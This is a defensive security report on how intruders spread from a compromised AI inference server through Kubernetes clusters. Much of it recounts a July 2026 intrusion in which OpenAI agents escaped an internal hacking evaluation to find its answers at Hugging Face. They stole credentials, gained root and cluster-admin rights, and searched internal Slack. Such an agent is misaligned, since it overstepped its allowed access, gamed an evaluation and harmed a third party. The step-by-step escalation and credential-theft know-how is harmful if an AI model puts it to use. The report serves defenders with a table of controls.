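# Lateral movement from a compromised AI inference server: how it spreads through a cloud cluster and how to limit it

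## What an inference fleet is made of

An inference server is a machine or container that loads a trained AI model and uses it to answer requests. Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and other AI services run many of these servers. An operator's fleet is everything it runs for this purpose, often across several clusters of machines. The servers in a fleet depend on shared services and sometimes on each other. They load the same model files, start from the same software packages, take work from the same queue and hold credentials for the same cloud accounts. An intruder who controls one server can often use these connections to reach others, which security engineers call lateral movement. How far the intruder gets depends largely on how the operator has connected the parts of the fleet.

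### The path of one request

When someone pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks who is asking and passes the request on. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes such a service at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Each caller presents an API key (a secret string that identifies the account), and the gateway applies that account's spending limit, rate limit and list of permitted models. Every prompt passes through the gateway, but the gateway needs no GPU, the type of processor that does a model's arithmetic. In the cluster described in *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026), the gateway routes and meters requests and runs no models.

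The request may then have to wait. In a simple fleet each server keeps its own line of waiting requests. Larger fleets tend to hold them centrally, and Sisodia (2026), in *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane*, gives the reason: a request that waits in one central queue can still go to whichever server is best placed when its turn comes, while a request already sent to a busy server is stuck behind earlier work. The central queue is also where the operator sets priorities between tenants, the customers or teams whose workloads share the machines. (Sisodia calls the software that does this an inference control plane. It is separate from the Kubernetes control plane, which decides what programs run on the cluster in the first place.)

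A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. In the second, decode, it produces the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, reading the cache at each step. Computing power limits prefill and memory speed limits decode, so many large operators run the two phases on different servers.

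NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a page of documentation for its Dynamo serving software, describes the resulting path. A frontend turns the text into tokens. A router picks a prefill server, which computes the KV cache and returns the details needed to fetch it. The router attaches those details to the request and sends it to a decode server. The decode server copies the cache directly from the first server's GPU to its own and generates the reply, which streams back through the frontend to the user. Answering a single question about a contract therefore leaves data on at least two GPU servers.

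An inference server may also have access to other servers' memory. *RTP-LLM* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's production system, which serves over 100 million users. A central scheduler tracks which servers are running, how busy they are and which pieces of KV cache each one holds. A server that needs a piece of cache looks in its own GPU memory, then its own main memory, then the main memory of other servers, and finally shared storage. It reads the other servers' memory by RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without going through its operating system. Operators have a strong reason to share this much, since *RTP-LLM* reports that better scheduling and cache reuse let Alibaba cut its prefill machines by 75%.

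Each server runs the model using a program called an inference engine. vLLM, an open-source engine, appears in most of the systems described here. It groups requests from many users into batches and runs each batch through the model together. When the service starts, the engine copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into GPU memory and keeps them there unchanged for as long as it runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). A busy inference server therefore holds all or part of the model, along with the prompts of everyone in the current batch.

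### What stands around the engine

Many operators run their engines on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing containers. A container is a packaged program that shares its machine's operating system kernel but is kept apart from other programs. Kubernetes starts containers in pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as one or more containers that run together on the same machine and share the pod's storage and network connection. An inference server's pod typically contains the engine and perhaps one or two helper programs. The machine a pod runs on is called a node, and in a GPU fleet it is often a single chassis with eight GPUs.

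Kubernetes divides a cluster into worker nodes and a control plane. Each node runs an agent, the kubelet, which keeps the pods assigned to that node running. The control plane consists of an API server, through which the other parts read and change the state of the cluster, a database that stores this state, a scheduler that assigns pods to nodes, and controllers that correct any drift from what the operator asked for. A pod proves its identity to the control plane with a service account token, which Kubernetes puts in every pod by default. The operator decides what the token permits, which can range from almost nothing to starting new pods on any node.

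Some fleets use other schedulers, which also have to control who may start what. The humanities cluster launches its models through Slurm, a job scheduler common in research computing. According to *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities*, every model starts under a single trusted service account, and its container runs through a Docker service with root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. Ordinary users' jobs take a separate, unprivileged path. This separation protects the models from the users more than it protects them from each other, since one account can launch them all.

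A rented cloud machine also has a metadata service, a local address where programs can get the machine's cloud credentials instead of storing keys. Unless the operator blocks the address, a pod on the machine may be able to request those credentials too.

Weights come from a model store. *ShuntServe* (2026) uses a remote storage server, from which each machine downloads only the part of the model it will run. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a deployment guide for a large model from Moonshot AI, has all the workers mount a shared disk, on storage that many nodes can read and write at once. Whether a worker could alter the files depends on how the operator sets up the mount. The guide also has the operator save, as a cluster secret, an access token for Hugging Face, the public site that hosts the model.

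The engine's software comes from an image registry, which stores the packaged images that nodes use to start containers. A monitoring system collects measurements and logs from every node, which sometimes contain fragments of prompts. A directory service lets workers find each other. In NVIDIA's software, each worker registers its address at startup, and the others watch the list for changes. GPU nodes also need drivers and runtime components, which the test cluster in *Beyond Microservices* (2026) installs automatically with a tool called the GPU Operator. Nearly all of these supporting services have a connection to every server that answers users' questions.

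### One model across several servers

Some models are too big for one server. Kimi K3, the model in NVIDIA's guide, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and the cloud provider Hyperstack measured its files at about 1,561 GB. An NVIDIA H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has roughly 1,130 GB and can't hold the model. NVIDIA's configuration for that hardware runs a single copy on 32 GPUs, or four such servers, which also leaves room for the KV cache. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the model barely fits in one server with eight of the newer B300 GPUs and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 GPUs. Even where the model fits in one server, vLLM's *Kimi K3* deployment page recommends several servers for production traffic.

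Plenty of serving still happens on one machine, though, and splitting is mainly used for the largest models and the busiest services. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, ran GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, on a single four-GPU unit after compressing its weights to about 465 GB. In the job history of the shared cluster behind *OmniPilot* (2026), the vast majority of production inference jobs were single-node requests.

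Engineers split a model in a few different ways, often in combination. Tensor parallelism cuts up each layer. If a layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W, the engine can cut W into W₁ and W₂, cut x to match, and place the pieces on two GPUs. One computes W₁x₁ and the other W₂x₂, and the layer's output is the sum:

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

Neither GPU can start the next layer until it has the other's half. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) describes a standard scheme in which this exchange happens twice per layer, so a model with 60 layers needs 120 exchanges for every token it generates. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each group of GPUs a run of whole layers, and each group passes its output to the next, which takes far fewer messages. Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers (Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, 2025), so the natural arrangement for Kimi K3 on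 H200s is tensor parallelism among the eight GPUs in each server and pipeline parallelism across the four servers.

A third method, expert parallelism, suits models made of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per expert layer and uses 16 of them for each token. The engine spreads the experts over many GPUs and sends each token's data to the GPUs that hold its 16, so in a large deployment every server may exchange data with every other.

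All of this requires each server to act on the messages it receives from the others without checking them. A server that receives the list of numbers W₂x₂ doesn't hold W₂, so it can't tell whether the numbers are right, and a wrong value goes straight into the reply. Workers also take instructions from a lead process about what to run next. A server could at least verify who sent a message, but PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for much of this traffic, leaves out authorisation and encryption for speed, as PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* explains. vLLM's *Security* guide therefore tells operators to keep the servers on an isolated network. It is safest for a defender to treat the four servers that share one copy of Kimi K3 as a single machine and to assume that if one is compromised, the others are too.

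### How AI fleets differ from web fleets

Large web fleets have most of these parts too, including gateways, queues, registries and control planes. Inference fleets differ in a few ways. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a server loads the file. GPU drivers and the tools that manage them have high privileges on the node. An inference pod often carries many credentials, such as those for the cluster, the cloud account, the model store and the queue. The fast links between GPU servers bypass checks that ordinary network traffic would go through. Each inference server also holds valuable weights and private prompts in its own memory, whereas a typical web server fetches its valuable data from a separate database.

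### An example fleet

An example fleet might have 200 GPU servers with eight GPUs each, a realistic size for one popular service. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its two main models occupied an average of about 227 eight-GPU servers over one day in February 2025, and 278 at the peak, according to figures reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

The 200 servers form two Kubernetes clusters, A and B, each with 100 servers and its own control plane. Cluster A runs 25 copies of a very large model, with each copy spread across four servers. Cluster B runs 100 copies of smaller models, one per server. Both clusters pull container images from one registry, and all 200 servers take requests from one queue.

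The fleet's attack surface is all the points where an intruder could enter a system or move further into it. It includes the public gateway, the registry's login, the ports that workers open to each other, and any model file that a server loads from outside. A server's blast radius is the set of systems and data an intruder can reach from it, which in the example depends on the settings. If an intruder controls one server in cluster A, the blast radius is at least four servers, because its three partners accept its messages. If the network lets any pod connect to any other in the cluster, the intruder can also reach the remaining 96 servers in cluster A. If the server's registry credential allows writing as well as reading, the intruder could tamper with an image that both clusters use, which would extend the blast radius to all 200 servers despite the boundary between A and B.

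### How an intruder spreads

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use "to enter and control remote systems on a network". A slightly wider definition is more useful for inference fleets: an intruder's use of one compromised system to gain access to others. This is because an intruder who reads another server's KV cache has gained something important without controlling that server. MITRE adds that intruders may bring their own tools or use legitimate credentials with the tools already in place, which can be harder to notice. Among the catalogue's entries, stolen application tokens correspond directly to a pod's credentials, tainted shared content to a poisoned model store, and misuse of software deployment tools to a captured control plane.

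This report separates four steps of an attack because different defences stop each one. Entering a server usually means getting code to run inside the engine's container. Escaping the container means breaking through to the node underneath, where the intruder may be able to read the memory of other pods and use the node agent's credentials. This is a form of privilege escalation. *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network with few permissions but need higher ones to reach their objectives. Using credentials means presenting a token or key found on the server to another service that accepts it. Crossing the network means connecting from the server to another machine that listens for connections.

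An intrusion needn't include all four, or follow that order. If a pod has a powerful token, an intruder can move freely through the cluster without escaping the container. Configuration can also make a step unnecessary. *Beyond Pre-Training* reports a multi-server experiment in which pods used their node's network directly instead of a separate pod network. That was a training job, but a program in an inference pod with the same setting could also connect to anything the node can, without leaving its container.

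## How an inference server is compromised in the first place

An inference server takes in model files, user requests, images that users link to, and updates to its own software from outside. An intruder can use any of these to run code in the engine's container. Sometimes the operator has left a port open, and the intruder can connect directly. Each route needs its own control. For example, a strong password on the gateway does not protect against a harmful model file that the operator downloads.

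### Model files that run code

Many older models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can call Python functions, so whoever writes the file can run a program of their choice on the machine that loads it. The program runs as soon as the engine opens the file, before the server answers any requests, and has the same access as the engine. In 2024, researchers used a malicious model to get into Hugging Face's hosted inference service. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reported another Hugging Face flaw through which malicious models could run code.

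The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file has a short header with the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers, which the engine only has to copy into memory. PyTorch's loader now limits pickle files to plain data by default, which helps with old files, but that filter could contain a flaw. Safetensors does nothing about the Python files that come with some models to define a new architecture. vLLM runs those files only if the operator turns on a setting, and some models won't start without it.

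A sensible rule is to load only safetensors files, leave that setting off, and convert any older file on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. The operator can also record a checksum (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) for each approved file and have every server compare it before loading. If a model needs custom code, someone has to read the code and put that exact version in the model store.

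### Endpoints without a password

An attacker needs no exploit to misuse a server that answers anyone who connects. According to Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Securing the AI Agent*, an outsider can use such a server's GPUs for free, copy or tamper with its models, and, on workflow tools that have a step for running code, run programs on the host. Some of the less serious kinds of access can also lead to running programs on the host. For example, an outsider who can tell a server which model to download may be able to give it a harmful file.

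*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested a sample of 384 exposed instances of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. The function for downloading a model responded to callers without a password in 67% of cases, and the function for deleting one did so in 28%.

An operator can protect the engine by having it listen only on an internal address, blocking its port at the firewall, and requiring a key even from internal callers. The operator also has to change any key that came with the software. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a scan in which 294 of 3,074 gateways accepted the example admin key.

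### Flaws in the code that handles requests

An inference engine interprets whatever a caller sends, and a mistake in the code that does this can give the caller control of the server. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes two such flaws. Vulnerable versions of vLLM unsafely unpacked a data field in the request, which let anyone who could send a prompt exploit the pickle problem. A 2024 flaw in Ollama let a caller choose the registry from which the server would fetch a model, and file paths from that registry could lead outside the model folder. The software that moves cache and messages between GPU servers has had similar flaws.

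Accepting images and video also exposes the server to bugs in the libraries that decode them. These libraries are large and old, and a malformed file can corrupt their memory. When a user sends the address of an image, the engine downloads it from inside the operator's network. An engine that doesn't check the address might fetch from places the user can't reach (server-side request forgery), such as the cloud metadata service. An operator can limit downloads to approved domains, refuse redirects to other addresses, and decode media in a separate process without credentials. The text a model generates is also untrusted input, because a user can steer what the model writes and the engine then parses that text for tool calls and structured data.

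The main control for known flaws is to patch them promptly. Exploited flaws accounted for 31% of breaches across all industries, up from 20% a year earlier and ahead of stolen credentials, according to Verizon's breach report as cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Patching depends on knowing what is running, but ordinary security scanners are poor at identifying AI software. Yang and colleagues report that many scanners have no signatures for these programs and misread their version numbers. The engine llama.cpp, for example, uses build numbers such as b7824, which a tool that expects something like 2.3.1 can't compare. A scan of an inference fleet may therefore find no flaws only because the scanner didn't recognise the software.

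### Poisoned packages

An engine depends on many open-source packages. If an attacker takes over one of them and publishes a harmful version, the operator's own build system installs it. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Speed Defeats AI Security* mentions a March 2026 attack of this kind on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library. A harmful package can also reach many servers without the intruder having to move between them. In the example fleet, a harmful package in an image that both clusters use would reach all 200 servers with the next rollout.

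The usual control is to pin every package to an exact version and checksum, and to install only from an internal copy that the operator has reviewed. Many operators also wait a few days before installing new releases, since other users often notice a poisoned version quickly. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a reasonable compromise is to hold back only routine upgrades and give security fixes a separate, fast review.

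### How many servers are exposed

Hou and colleagues found 320,102 public AI services as of April 20, 2025, a count that security researchers often repeat. They searched FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines, for 15 tools by their usual port numbers, page titles and response headers. Just under half of the services, 155,423, were Ollama. Dedicated inference engines made up about 4%, including 6,077 results for vLLM, and most of the rest were chat interfaces and programming notebooks.

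More recent counts differ widely. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, which scans the whole public IPv4 address space, found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up from 164,088 in October 2025. The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, a workflow tool that connects to models and stores credentials but doesn't run models itself. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed endpoints in September 2026, of which 2% had an HTTP authentication gate.

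Much of the difference comes from what each study includes. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* gives another Censys count of about 183,000 addresses across 43 tools for October 2025. That differs by about 19,000 from Censys's other total for the same month.

Studies of a single program disagree even more. For Ollama alone, Hou and colleagues found 155,423 servers using FOFA. Researchers at Cisco Talos found just over 1,100 using the search engine Shodan, most of them within ten minutes, according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025). *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports about 25,000 from a Shodan search in April 2026. The search engines, search terms and effort all differed, so the gaps between these counts surely don't reflect real changes in the number of Ollama servers.

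Researchers also count different units. In the FOFA data, 6,206 of the "services" shared one domain name and two IP addresses, so they are unlikely to be 6,206 separate AI servers. Hou and colleagues attribute this pattern to automated hosting from templates.

Studies also define "open" differently. Intruder, a security company, sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. Hou and colleagues tried many functions besides chat and got a response from 80% of their Ollama sample, but from only 3% of their vLLM sample. The vLLM figure could mean that operators lock vLLM more often, or that many of the matches weren't vLLM engines. The 2% in the Mysterium study concerns HTTP gates, and an endpoint without one isn't necessarily open, because many web applications show their login page to anyone and check the password afterwards.

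The counts of exposed servers are good evidence that people often deploy this software without protection, but they can't show how many large private fleets an intruder could enter, or how far the intruder would get inside. An internet scan of the example fleet would find its gateway and perhaps nothing else, whether the 200 servers behind it were well separated or all accepted each other's commands. Many of the exposed servers may also be hobby machines with nothing behind them to spread to.

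### What arrives at an exposed server

A honeypot is a decoy system that records what intruders try to do. Hammouchi and Lenzini, at the University of Luxembourg, built one called InferD that imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, as well as commercial model interfaces. It runs no model. It answers each request from a store of prewritten replies, with small random changes so that the replies don't look identical, and logs what the caller wanted without carrying it out. As a backstop, the operating system blocks every new outgoing connection from the decoy. (A decoy like this may itself appear in the exposure counts.)

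Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, though nobody had advertised the server's address. Requests came from 2,342 IP addresses in 61 countries and totaled 24,192. Of those addresses, 71% sent only one request, and a substantial share belonged to known scanning services. Of all requests, 64% were only for the front page or the list of models. On the Ollama decoy, callers mostly asked for open models small enough for consumer hardware. This suggests they wanted free computing power, though Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge that Ollama attracts people who want small models anyway.

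In a more serious attack, three addresses sent the LiteLLM decoy 601 requests, each with a program hidden inside. The requests targeted a feature that tests an external tool by starting it, so a real server would have run the attackers' program. Microsoft (2026) describes a real intrusion through an exposed LiteLLM gateway, where the intruders may have exploited a flaw in this feature.

The program was built to collect credentials. According to the researchers' analysis, it would have searched the settings of every running process for about 80 kinds of key, read configuration files and mounted secrets, requested the machine's cloud credentials from the metadata service, and used those to open the operator's password stores. A second version, which appeared three days later, could also query the Kubernetes control plane with the pod's service account token. The quick update suggests that someone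 was actively developing the program. Stealing GPU time requires none of this access, so the program was probably meant for reaching other systems. It would have returned its results inside the normal reply to the request, so an alarm triggered only by unusual outgoing connections would not have gone off.

The evidence is limited. It comes from one decoy, and the program never ran, so the study shows what the senders intended but not how far they would have got. Nobody used the fake keys the researchers had planted or carried on a longer session with the decoy's tools. Skilled intruders may have left after testing the decoy with a question that needs a real model to answer.

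### The trusted-network assumption

Hammouchi and Lenzini trace much of this exposure to developers designing AI serving software for a trusted network and leaving the operator to provide one. Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, has a dashboard with no login because its developers expect a firewall around the cluster. Attackers used Ray's interface on exposed clusters in a campaign that researchers named ShadowRay. Ollama accepts only local connections when first installed, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network the machine is on. vLLM and PyTorch are also designed for a trusted network between GPU servers. The Model Context Protocol, a newer standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't require authentication by default either, and Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services that use it in April 2026.

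Assuming that the network is trusted can be reasonable, because checking every message takes time and a research group with one locked-down cluster may not need the checks. But the developers can't see the network their software will run on, and the operator may not know about the assumption. If someone opens a cloud firewall rule for a quick test, that can make the assumption false without producing any error message.

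A firewall around the whole fleet keeps outsiders out, but a compromised server is already behind it, and every other server trusts its messages. An operator who fixes only the firewall protects the first server but leaves the other 199 exposed to attack from inside the fleet.

### Faster attackers

Small oversights are becoming more dangerous because AI agents now do much of the searching for them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Johnson reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and said that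 good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But attacks are now faster and cheaper. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are fairly easy to detect for now, though the NCSC warned that later ones may be harder to spot.

That finding is encouraging for defenders, since the controls in this section are mostly ordinary good practice, but it covers only the attacks the agency had seen by November. A week later, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised putting less on the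 internet and patching within hours. Patching can't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so good practice may stop a smaller share of attacks in future.

### Why to plan for a breach

Even good prevention leaves a large fleet with a real chance of a breach. Suppose that each of the 200 servers in the example fleet has a 0.5% chance of compromise in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one is then

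1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If better prevention halves the risk for each server, the figure falls to about 39%. These numbers are invented, and real servers aren't independent. Servers that run the same image have the same flaws, so an intruder who can break into one can often break into many others.

Prevention is worth the effort, but neither percentage measures what happens after an intruder gets in. The intruder could reach four servers or all 200 from a single entry, depending on how the operator has set up credentials and connections.

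## From one worker to several clusters: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders who had begun by running code in one pod at the model-hosting site Hugging Face gained administrator rights over several of its Kubernetes clusters in under 13 hours. The first machine was not an inference server but a dataset-processing worker, which opened datasets uploaded by users and extracted their contents. The route from pod to cluster would be the same for an inference server, because it used nothing specific to datasets. An inference pod also has a service account token and a metadata service on its node, and it runs alongside privileged programs in a cluster that stores keys for other services.

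The intruders were AI agents from OpenAI that had left an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the evaluation's answers and were looking for them.

On July 27, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI later released a technical report on what its agents had done. The two companies agree on most of the route, but a few of their differences affect which controls would have worked.

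### The size of the intrusion

Hugging Face's interactive replay of the incident counts 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13. Much of this activity took place outside Hugging Face. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the company's production systems on July 11 and were active there for about two and a half days. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 4,914 actions on July 9 and 10, before the agents got in. The busiest day was Saturday, July 11, with 7,677 actions, when the agents spread from one pod to several clusters.

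The agents ran code on 41 dataset workers inside Hugging Face, according to OpenAI. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that they had root on 11 nodes. The agents reached additional workers largely by reusing the same flaw, since every worker ran the same software. Getting root on a node took several further steps, each of which depended on a permission that Hugging Face could have removed.

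### From the pod to the node

A dataset on Hugging Face can include a configuration file that tells the worker where to find the data. The agents uploaded one that pointed to files on the worker's own disk, and the worker returned the contents. As Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) explains, this step ran no code, but it gave the agents the pod's environment settings, which held cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. (Delinea sells identity-security products, and its analysis concentrates on credentials.)

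Hugging Face allowed the worker to fetch data only from approved web addresses, and this rule had blocked an earlier attempt to make it contact the metadata service. Reading a local file involves no web address, so the rule didn't apply.

A second flaw let the agents run code. The worker evaluated the text in one field of a dataset's description as a template instead of treating it as plain data. Inference engines face a similar risk, since many models come with configuration files and templates that the engine reads. Stricter parsing would have closed both flaws. Keeping long-lived keys out of the pod's settings would also have made the first flaw much less useful to the agents.

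At 10:10 UTC on July 11, the agents read the pod's service account token. They also got the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service, which they could now contact directly because their code was running inside the pod. In Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, which Hugging Face used, a node proves its identity to the control plane with its cloud credentials, so the agents could act as the node. Hatagale observes that operators rarely decide to let pods reach the metadata service, and that pods have this access by default. Hugging Face has since blocked this access for all workloads.

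A node's identity doesn't by itself give control of a cluster. OpenAI describes another agent that obtained the same kind of credentials through a different worker. That agent could read the records of its own node and pod, but the control plane refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets.

The node's identity was valuable because it could be used to get tokens for the other pods on the node. A node needs tokens for the pods it runs, so the control plane issues them on request. Researchers at Calif tested this on Amazon's service and found that anyone with a node's credentials could impersonate any pod on that node. They also pointed out that most operators don't pay attention to which pods share a node, so a sensitive pod can easily end up next to an exposed one.

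At Hugging Face, one of the neighbouring pods belonged to a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to other pods. The agents obtained 24-hour tokens for the driver, whose role (its set of permissions) allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. Inference nodes often run similar software, such as the driver that mounts the shared disk of model weights and the tools that manage the GPUs.

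By 19:53 UTC the agents had used the storage driver's permissions to start a privileged pod with the node's disk mounted inside it. A privileged pod has nearly all the powers of its node, so this gave them root on the node. Hugging Face had no admission policy to block such pods, and the agents repeated the step on other nodes.

In OpenAI's slightly different account of this stage, an agent used a token request and access to the node's kubelet to "enter a privileged workload" and from there reach the node. If that workload was already running, a policy that only checks new pods wouldn't have stopped the agent. Storage drivers commonly run with high privileges because they have to mount disks on the node. An operator should therefore also limit who can run commands inside existing privileged pods.

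### From the node to other clusters

Between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC, the agents read the cluster's stored secrets. One secret object, a single entry in the cluster's store of passwords and keys, contained 136 keys. In a passage quoted by Delinea, Hugging Face wrote that everything the agents did that day and the next "descends from it". Kubernetes controls access to a secret object as a whole, so anyone allowed to read one of the 136 keys could read them all. Hugging Face could have split the object so that each service could read only its own keys.

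One of these keys let new machines join Hugging Face's private network, which runs on software from Tailscale. According to Tailscale (2026), the key was reusable, and every machine that joined with it got the same access as a continuous-integration machine, which automatically builds and tests code. The agents copied the key to sandboxes outside Hugging Face and joined the network from there. They could then reach internal systems without going through the compromised pod, so limits on the pod's connections would no longer have stopped them.

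Tailscale reports that the agents used the key to enrol 181 machines of their own, and Delinea and Hatagale also describe 181 enrolments. noze writes instead that the agents reached 181 enrolled devices, which would suggest that they had access to 181 of Hugging Face's machines. Tailscale is well placed to know, and its version is almost certainly correct. The number of separate machines may be lower, since Delinea reports that most of the enrolments came from one sandbox.

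NetFoundry's *Hugging Face Breach* gives a better indication of what the agents could see. When they requested a list of machines on the network, they got 22, including a connector to the company's source code. They may not have been able to enter all 22, because the list can include devices that a member has no permission to contact. NetFoundry, which sells a competing product, argues that a private network shouldn't give its members such a list. Tailscale recommends replacing the reusable key with a short-lived identity that the cloud provider issues to each machine. That would have stopped the agents from joining with a copied key, but an attacker could still get the list from a compromised machine that belonged on the network.

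Another of the 136 keys belonged to an internal connector, a service that gives staff and tools access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for many clusters and placed it in *system:masters*, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. At 22:43 UTC, the agents used the credential and became full administrators of two clusters within one second. Other clusters had the same setting, and according to Delinea the agents reached most of them.

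The agents took nearly ten hours to get from reading the pod's token to controlling the node, then less than three more to reach other clusters. The boundary between clusters gave little protection because one credential worked on both sides. In the example fleet, a management tool with the same setting would let an intruder go from one server in cluster A to all of cluster B, even if the two clusters' GPU servers had no network connection to each other.

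OpenAI's description of the final access is narrower. OpenAI says the connector listed about 54 destinations and that an agent obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access". It also says agents created pods in two other connected clusters on July 12, at least one of which was privileged and had the host's disk mounted. The descriptions may differ partly because the agents had more rights than they used. An account in *system:masters* can change anything in a cluster, even if an intruder only uses it to look around.

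### Where the route could have broken

Most of the controls in this table come from Hatagale's checklist, Tailscale's recommendations and the changes that Hugging Face made after the intrusion.

| Link | Permission that allowed it | Control that would have broken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code execution in one pod | The worker could read local files and evaluate templates that an uploader supplied | Treat uploaded configuration as plain data and refuse references to local files |
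| The node's cloud credentials | Pods could contact the metadata service | Block the metadata service from pods |
| The storage driver's tokens | A node can request tokens for the pods it runs | Keep exposed workloads off nodes with powerful pods, and give drivers that must run everywhere few rights |
| A privileged pod | The storage driver could create pods anywhere in the cluster | Remove that right from the driver's role |
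| Root on the node | The cluster accepted privileged pods that mounted the node's disk | Refuse such pods with an admission policy |
| The 136 keys | One read permission covered keys for many unrelated services | Split the secret object and let each service read only its own keys |
| The private network | A reusable key admitted any machine that held it | Issue a short-lived identity to each approved machine |
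| Several clusters | One connector credential had full administrator rights on many clusters | Give the connector a separate credential with limited rights on each cluster |

The agents had options besides the route shown in the table, so any one of the eight controls would not necessarily have ended the intrusion. For example, they already had a database password from the first file they read, and using it didn't require a privileged pod.

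Delinea considers blocking the metadata service the most valuable change, because it was a simple setting and would have kept the agents from acting as the node. That is plausible if they reached the 136 keys through the node. But OpenAI reports that an agent read the connector's credential with a compromised worker's service account token. If that token could read the credential on its own, the agents could have reached the other clusters even with the metadata service blocked. An operator should still block the metadata service, and also check what the pod's own token can read.

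### What held

Some of Hugging Face's controls did stop the agents. The best example is the site's main production database. The agents tried to connect twice, and both attempts timed out because the database accepted connections only from approved addresses over a private link. A stolen password wouldn't have helped, because the connection failed before the database could check one.

The agents did get into a different database, which stored operational data for the dataset service. They logged in six minutes after gaining root on the node, using the password from the pod's environment settings. The workers needed this database, so a network rule that cut them off would also have broken the service. Network allowlists work well for blocking systems that a server never needs, but for the systems it does need, the operator has to limit what the server's credential can do and how long it lasts.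 The same would apply to an inference server, which needs its request queue and model store.

Hugging Face's systems also refused 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The cloud account rejected every change the agents tried to make with the node's credentials. The agents sent the destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether an account has permission to make a change without making it. Real requests would have needed the same permissions, so the refusals are still good evidence that the permissions worked.

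None of these controls depended on anyone noticing the intrusion. The response did, and it was delayed because Hugging Face's monitoring software connected the warning signs but didn't alert the on-call team as it should have.

### What the agents accessed

Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the evaluation's problems, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also read records of searches on the dataset service. In its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It also verified that its container images and published packages were clean. These findings matter outside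 Hugging Face because many inference fleets download their models from the site.

The "five datasets" figure covers only customer content, and the agents accessed much more. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the private network, several cloud environments and the company's messaging system. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes agents searching Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their evaluation. The researchers also found Hugging Face keys in public links that stayed online for more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face told them it had revoked all the exposed keys in July, so the links no longer gave access to anything.

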